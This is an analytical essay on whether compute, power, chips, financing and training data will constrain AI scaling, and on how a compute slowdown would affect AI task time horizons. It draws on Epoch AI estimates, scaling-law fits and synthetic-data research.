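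The 2024 study already gave a good reason for this change. Building and running gas power plants for a set of H100s would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware, or perhaps 40% by 2030. A company that can afford the chips can therefore afford the electricity, even at a high price, but getting a power connection quickly is harder.

### Why larger clusters take longer

Growth in computing power could slow even if money and electricity were available, because larger projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimated this lead time, from planning a project to using the result, for different amounts of investment by one laboratory.

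| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

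Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what the new models earn, and then decide on the next, because a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if the returns were poor. Each wait is longer than the last, so the delays accumulate. If investors committed all the money at the start, these lead times would delay growth only once.

In 2025 OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, which moves the date to around 2035. But elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI puts the added time at eight months and considers four months plausible.

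AI laboratories have so far expanded their computing power faster than this argument suggests. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

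Lead times have also proved flexible. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years would have been normal. Very large sites can open one building at a time, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. But no laboratory has yet invested enough to need new chip factories, which would cause the longest delays. OpenAI's forecast may show some slowing. If the company reaches 12 GW by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

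The argument also applies to a laboratory's total compute, not directly to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share of the total. That would leave less compute for experiments and customers.

### Power and permission in late 2026

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State. The largest site in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, now the owner of xAI. Epoch AI's September ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put it at about 946 MW, already close to the 1 to 5 GW that the 2024 study expected for single sites by 2030.

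The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If this continues, it will pass 5 GW in late 2028. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, forecasts training systems of only 2 GW in 2028. Planned capacity is a poor guide to what will be built on time. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, is due to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but in April 2026 it had 0.3 GW in operation, with six more American sites under construction.

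Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW of power by 2028. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but the 2024 study found that connecting a new plant to the grid took five years on average. New transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two. Companies can avoid part of this wait by generating electricity on site with gas turbines, or with solar panels and batteries. They can also rent from developers who already have a large grid connection, as Anthropic is doing at five sites with different owners.

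Getting permission to use power can be difficult even where the power already exists. Amazon wanted to buy 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, and two utilities asked regulators to hold it to the 300 MW it was already buying. They argued that Amazon would otherwise avoid its share of grid costs. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said there were places for 1 GW data centres but finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Political decisions can change faster than power lines can be built, so it is hard to predict how much either obstacle will slow construction after 2028.

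### Chips and memory

There are clearer signs that chips are scarce. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

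Broadcom, which ships Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Part of the increase came from switching to a more powerful chip. One quarter of such growth does not show that the whole industry can grow this fast, because other manufacturers need the same factories and memory.

High-bandwidth memory was already scarce in 2024, when its makers had sold nearly everything they could produce until 2026. Much of the growth in output came from converting production lines for ordinary memory chips. The shortage matters most for running trained models. To produce each new token, the chips must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation. Agents make this worse because their records are very long.

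Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that the world's capacity to run a given model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it combines tokens from large and small models, and people use more tokens when models become cheaper. Supply may also be growing faster than they estimated, since Epoch AI later found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Even so, demand growth near tenfold a year would force laboratories to choose between serving customers and doing research.

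### How long laboratories can outgrow the industry

The leading laboratories have been able to increase their computing power faster than chip production has grown because most AI chips were being used for other things. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (these two, xAI, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The rest was used to run smaller developers' models, recommend videos and advertisements, or serve other cloud customers.

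This headroom could run out soon. In Epoch AI's example, two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry. If other leading laboratories expand at the same pace, the limit will come earlier.

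### Whether anyone can pay for it

Even if the industry could build enough chips and power plants, someone would have to pay for them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter. If the trend continues, spending will reach $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

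AI companies earn far less than that, but their revenue is growing faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Later reports, which rely on unnamed sources, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*) and OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). At those rates, the two companies would together earn about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the cloud companies are investing.

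The gap is smaller than it looks, because the equipment lasts for several years. The $770 billion for 2026 comes to about $154 billion a year when spread over five years, the length of Anthropic's lease on its newest chips. Another $1 trillion in 2027 adds $200 billion a year. The two years of investment would therefore have to bring in roughly $350 billion a year, not counting electricity, staff and interest. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to provide all of it, their revenue would need to rise about 2.6-fold, which would take less than a year if it tripled annually. But the equipment also earns money from advertising and other cloud services. Spending on this scale would therefore need roughly one more year of very fast growth to pay off.

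Laboratories still have to commit to buying compute before they know how much their customers will want. Axios points out that buying too much reduces their profits, and buying too little sends customers to competitors. The Information describes capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck, after a discussion with executives of three cloud companies that rent out AI chips. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that 1 GW of capacity can cost $50 billion.

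Recent borrowing to fund Anthropic's computing power is evidence on the other side. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the possible loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion but asked for 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's support and is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres, with similar support from Google.

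Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This seems right for the next year or two. It also weakens the lead-time argument, since these lenders did not wait for the revenue to arrive. But only 13% of the money for chips came without a supplier's promise, and Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way by 2028. Anthropic's deals took about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, and at that rate 20 GW would require about $900 billion. Lenders would have to trust AI companies much more without a supplier's promise, or suppliers would have to accept far larger risks.

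Over a longer period, the size of the economy becomes the limit. AI investment of $1 trillion is almost 1% of annual world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories have used up their headroom, fourfold growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper for the same performance. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output, and $32 trillion in 2032. No industry could sustain that growth unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

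The best argument that spending on computing power can keep growing is that revenue might grow just as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a yearly rate of about $40 billion, which is less than its reported revenue. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investing trillions would make sense if AI could do much of their work.

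But rapid revenue growth, like rapid spending growth, is hard to sustain. If the two laboratories' $135 billion tripled every year, it would exceed $10 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of the world's current wage bill. Revenue growth can therefore support the build-out for a few more years, but for it to continue after that, AI would have to take over a large part of human work or make the economy much larger. *Slowdown After 2028* argues on similar grounds that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

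If spending levelled off, total compute would still grow for years, because companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they have. Eventually they would retire old chips as fast as they bought new ones, and growth would depend on how much more compute each dollar buys, which has risen by an average of about 30% a year. A tenfold increase in compute, which takes 20 months at fourfold annual growth, would then take almost nine years.

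## What slower growth in computing power would do to AI capabilities

If computing power grows more slowly, the effect on AI progress depends on how much of the recent progress came from growth in computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if computing power grew half as fast, METR's time horizon would also grow half as fast.

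### From compute to time horizons

Their first equation links the horizon to training:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A therefore has the same effect as doubling C. F can be almost any smooth function. Their second equation describes how research raises efficiency:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Chan and colleagues use the same form, but with E as research labour instead of experimental compute. Dividing by efficiency, A, shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If efficiency falls behind, this fraction rises and efficiency grows faster, and the reverse happens if it gets ahead. The fraction settles when its numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. At recent growth rates, half of any gap closes within months.

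Now write g for a growth rate, and suppose that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by ε%. Then:

g(Y) = ε × [g(C) + (λ/β) × g(E)]

If a laboratory always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, R:

g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. This implies that ε was constant too, so the growth rate of horizons, g(Y), is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, g(R). Halving g(R) would therefore halve g(Y), and a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen. These growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute grows fourfold a year, halving its growth rate means it grows twofold a year.

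The time horizons of OpenAI's models doubled about as often as its research compute did. The table below assumes the same relationship would hold if compute grew more slowly. The last column covers growth in the horizon from 16 hours, the lower bound for the best model of early 2026, to 160 hours, or one working month.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Horizon doubles every | From 16 to 160 hours |
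|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.3-fold | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.8-fold | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| 1.3-fold | 32 months | 8.8 years |

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If ε is constant, a graph of horizon against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ in size but share training methods. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also used METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

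One shared slope explained most of the variation across 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate how much compute each model would have needed with a better balance between model size and training text, and R² rose to 0.949.

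The estimated slope (ε) is 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If λ/β is 0.95, an earlier estimate for OpenAI, then ε × (1 + λ/β) is about 0.89. That is close to the one-for-one relationship in OpenAI's history. The two figures come from different data, so their closeness gives the theory some support.

The support is limited because the test covers only two families of older models, which cannot show that ε stays constant at the frontier. It also does not measure whether efficiency depends on experimental compute. Some levelling off remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the line to bend, the fit improved slightly, to 0.972, and the projected delays became much longer.

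### Projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. One-week tasks arrive about two years later than on that trend, or seven years later with the bent line.

Even with the straight line, AI reaches one-month tasks at 80% success seven years late. The delay is longer than at 50% success because the 80% horizon is always shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and doublings take 7 months before the slowdown and 28 months after. If the 50% horizon reaches one month just as the slowdown begins, it gets there on time. The 80% horizon still needs two doublings, which take 56 months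 instead of 14, a delay of three and a half years.

Without a slowdown, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays a milestone by only about a year on the long-run trend and a few months on the recent one, according to the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. A slowdown would therefore matter most to users who need long tasks done reliably.

Whitfill and colleagues assume from the start that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion, so their forecasts are not evidence against one. Their equations leave out research labour, which means a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. Whitfill and Wu's data supported it only when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold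 a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But a large workforce of AI researchers could break the link between compute growth and horizon growth altogether.

### OpenAI's larger spending plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans repeatedly in 2026. In February it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* gives a higher figure from an unnamed source. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July investor presentation put the total at $856 billion.

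The new plans would make the projected slowdown smaller but would not eliminate it. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If spending grows at a constant rate from there, it must grow about 45% a year to reach the February plan's five-year total of $600 billion, and about 65% a year to reach the July plan's $856 billion. Because each dollar buys about 30% more compute every year, OpenAI's compute would grow 1.9-fold a year under the February plan and 2.1-fold under the July plan. If research keeps a constant share of that compute, the horizon would double every 13 months under the February plan and every 11 under the July plan, compared with every 7 months in the past.

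Research may not keep its share of computing power. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* describes financial documents from before OpenAI's latest funding round, in which the company expected to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028. A press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* puts the figure for 2026 at just over $25 billion, and shows spending rising only slightly in 2029 and falling below $100 billion in 2030 (the text has "million", evidently a slip). On that path, research spending more than doubles each year until 2028 and then stops growing, so nearly all further growth in research compute would come from cheaper chips.

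The plans could also fail. Even if OpenAI's revenue rises from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, as the company projected in July, investors would have to cover a $278 billion shortfall, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's disclosed compute contracts add up to $614 billion through 2030 if every project finishes on schedule, as cited by 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

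### Whether compute explains the faster progress since 2024

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizons had grown at a constant rate, but METR's figures since 2024 show them doubling every 89 days, or growing 17-fold a year. For horizons to have grown one-for-one with research compute, compute would also have had to grow 17-fold a year.

Computing power grew far more slowly than the horizon. OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year, and its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Across the industry, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On a logarithmic scale, even threefold growth in compute accounts for only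 about two fifths of the horizon's 17-fold growth.

Something else must have made compute more productive, and the effect of a future slowdown depends on what it was. If each increase in compute will keep lengthening the time horizon by more than it used to, halving compute growth would raise the doubling time from 89 days to 178, which is still shorter than in the trend since 2019. If laboratories instead found a large one-time improvement, growth will return to its old rate even if compute growth doesn't slow. AI assistance with research could also be responsible, as METR tentatively concluded for Anthropic's recent acceleration, in which case the equations leave out the main cause.

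Whatever the cause, the 2033 date now looks too late. Even at the slower average pace since 2019, horizons would reach one working month around the beginning of 2028, before the projected slowdown has much effect. This correction is rough because METR cannot reliably measure horizons that long. The slowdown would still delay progress to longer tasks and higher success rates.

### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

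OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how capabilities can improve while training compute falls. Each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP on that pattern for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year.

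The saving came from post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Labs had typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training had used so little compute to begin with.

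Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods would achieve the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving in pre-training as a rough estimate because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but each post-training test would have taken more compute, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training tasks. It was also under pressure to release something soon. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

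GPT-5 is consistent with the link between compute and capability, because the equations above use total research compute, and OpenAI's spending on that still rose. But it contradicts the assumption that compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate. It also suggests that part of the faster progress since 2024 was temporary. By one estimate, laboratories could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would require much larger training budgets. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

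### Using more compute after training

A laboratory that cannot afford larger training runs can instead use more inference compute, letting a finished model work longer on each task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to match the original. Larger models also gain more from each additional token on long, difficult tasks. A longer time horizon requires those tasks, so extra inference is a poor substitute for larger training runs there.

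A laboratory pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. OpenAI's inference expenses quadrupled in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, according to Business Standard. If each copy of a model needs more compute, the same chips can run fewer copies at once, as the technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes. That would weaken an intelligence explosion driven by huge numbers of copies doing research. But laboratories can recover part of the cost by training new models on the improved answers that extra inference produces.

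Toby Ord expects this burden to last. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so laboratories must pay for more inference to get the benefit. He also thinks reinforcement learning itself takes a lot of compute for the improvement it brings. On OpenAI's published graphs for o1, its first reasoning model, a hundred times the inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times the reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%, about half as much. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

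Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first systems able to do them may be expensive to run, but says the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

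Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its graphs, and there are only a few data points. In a separate study at much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the improvement from each increase in compute.

Both arguments can be right, because Ord's is about the cost of new capabilities and Epoch AI's is about the cost of existing ones. Falling prices would help existing capabilities spread, but a laboratory at the frontier would still pay the high initial price for each new one. Prices might also fall more slowly than Epoch AI estimates. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and there is probably a minimum size below which a model cannot be a capable agent. Better algorithms account for much of the fall in price, and laboratories found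 those algorithms while their experimental compute was growing rapidly. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, a compute slowdown would also slow the fall in the price of existing capabilities.

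## Whether training data runs short

Even a laboratory with all the chips it wants needs training data, which so far has mostly been text that people published on the web. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Good code, mathematics, medical data and text in languages other than English are especially scarce.

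### How much text people have written

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much text the indexed web holds, starting from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper gives a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

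Not all of this text is useful. Filtering experiments suggest that laboratories can use 10 to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. But they can train on the same text several times, and Villalobos and colleagues count this as multiplying the stock by up to five. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest known training sets of 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in under four years. The full model, which also allows for slower growth in compute, gives a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032.

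A larger stock of data would not delay the shortage by much. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock twice as large lasts only nine or ten months longer. Private posts and messages might add two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using them would also violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold them. Hiring writers would help even less. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

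How laboratories train their models matters more. Many train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, an article on the revised study, estimates that the stock would last until 2027 if laboratories used five times the recommended ratio of text to model size, and until 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio. Meta used ten times the recommended ratio for one version of Llama 3.

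Slower growth in computing power would delay the point at which training data runs short. Using the whole stock of data at the recommended ratio would take a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If the largest run of mid-2025 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, runs would reach that size in late 2028 if they grew fourfold a year, but not until about the beginning of 2031 if they grew 2.3-fold.

In 2022 the same team forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, which turned out to be wrong. The team had counted about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from books, papers and other curated sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can be better than curated text, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. It also showed that repeating text during training does little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

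Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. They cite Villalobos and colleagues for this, so it is not a separate estimate. Their claim is also firmer than the original, because Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to find other sources of data before the text runs out. Epoch AI came to a similar view in 2025, saying that human text might run out before 2030 but data as a whole would not.

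Images and video are the largest existing source of human-made training data besides text. In its 2024 study of scaling limits, Epoch AI assumed that the internet had about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and that each image and each second of video was worth 22 tokens of text. Together they would add more than 400 trillion tokens. The 22-token figure is little more than a guess, since one existing model uses 1,024 tokens for a single image.

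### Why a larger model is a poor substitute for more text

A laboratory that has run out of new text can still build a larger model. The Chinchilla scaling law shows how much that would help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.

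The original Chinchilla team estimated the other values from more than 400 training runs, but its fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a published graph and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The new values imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla team used for its own model. The team's published fit implied about 70.

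Suppose a laboratory has 15 trillion tokens of text and trains a model with 750 billion parameters, or 20 tokens per parameter. The limited size of the model adds 0.0357 to the loss, and the limited data adds 0.0316. A larger model can reduce only the first amount. The last column of the table below shows how much compute the laboratory would need to reach the same loss if it could increase text and model size together.

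| Parameters | Tokens | Compute used | Loss above E | Compute needed with enough text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion | 15 trillion | 1 | 0.067 | 1 |
| 7.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 10 | 0.048 | 7 |
| 75 trillion | 15 trillion | 100 | 0.039 | 22 |
| 750 trillion | 15 trillion | 1,000 | 0.035 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 15 trillion | Unlimited | 0.032 | 70 |

The first tenfold increase in model size alone is nearly as good as increasing model size and data together. The third takes ten times the compute for a gain that balanced growth would achieve with less than twice the compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same data could only match a balanced run that used 70 times the original compute and about 125 trillion tokens. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for 300 trillion tokens, using the original Chinchilla law, and found a limit equivalent to about a hundredfold increase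 in compute.

These numbers extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since the original runs used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. They also depend on the fitted values. With the original team's values, unlimited model size would remove only a third of the avoidable loss in this example, instead of half. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of the difficulties in estimating scaling laws, reports that the team's fitting method is still widely used. But any version of the formula has such a limit, because the data term does not shrink when the model grows.

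### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much repeated text is worth. They trained more than 400 models, some of them on the same text up to 1,500 times, and fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the original text plus its repetitions. R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and its estimated value was about 15.

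Training on the same text four times helps as much as training once on 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. In one comparison, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

In the example above, sixteen passes would make 15 trillion tokens as useful as about 157 trillion seen once, a 10.5-fold gain. But the estimate of 400 trillion tokens for the web already includes a gain of up to fivefold from repetition. Raising that to 10.5-fold would roughly double the stock, which would delay running out by less than a year at the 2024 growth rate.

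The formula also assumes that extra passes never do harm. But a model can start to memorise its training text, which makes its predictions of new text worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 passes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) corrects the problem with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) uses a newer formula in which too many passes raise the loss by an amount that depends on model size and the quantity of text. It also describes ensembling (training several models and combining their predictions) as promising.

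All of these methods use more compute to get more out of the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats the general case, in which text is fixed but compute is not, and a developer can use the extra compute for more passes over the text, a larger model or different regularisation. With only 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half compared with the standard recipe, but they used about 7,000 times as much compute. A frontier laboratory whose compute grew fourfold a year would need more than six years to increase it that much.

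Other kinds of data can also fill part of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code doubled the effective amount of data, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

### Training on text that models write

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, is potentially far more plentiful. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is less clear whether a model can learn anything new from such text.

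The best-known danger is model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite research by Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who found that when each model trains on the output of the last, the output becomes more uniform and less realistic. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million passages a model writes. A sample of a million passages has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If it does, a model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained only on its output.

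Model collapse happens because nothing from outside replaces what each generation loses. If the developer keeps human text in the mixture, the rare material stays available, and several of the studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that such mixtures reduce the problem. More varied data also helps. A reliable check adds outside information too, since it can reject a false proof even if the model assigns it a high probability. Model collapse is therefore a good reason not to train carelessly on unfiltered output, but it does not show that synthetic data must fail.

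The compute needed to generate training data seems manageable. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a model could write text good enough to train a successor that uses ten times as much training compute. The model would do this by reasoning step by step, which takes about ten times as much compute per answer. Generating the whole dataset would then take about as much compute as training the successor. This would double the total compute needed, which equals half a year of growth at the fourfold annual rate. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative because nobody had yet shown that the method worked for pre-training a frontier model.

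The quality of the check is a more serious limit. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems, and a check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers are then correct. On harder problems, which the model most needs to learn, it might be right only 1% of the time, and then only about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. Generating more answers doesn't improve these percentages.

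### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds the check into the training itself. For a programming task, it works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a task, such as a program with a fault, and a set of tests that a correct repair would pass.
2. The model makes several attempts, perhaps eight, each with its own reasoning and changes to the code.
3. A computer runs the tests on each attempt and records a pass or a fail.
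4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

Reasoning training needs very little human-written text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-written tokens to train its R1 model to reason, and that the model generated trillions of tokens from them. Developers instead need tasks of the right difficulty, and checks that a model cannot pass without solving the task.

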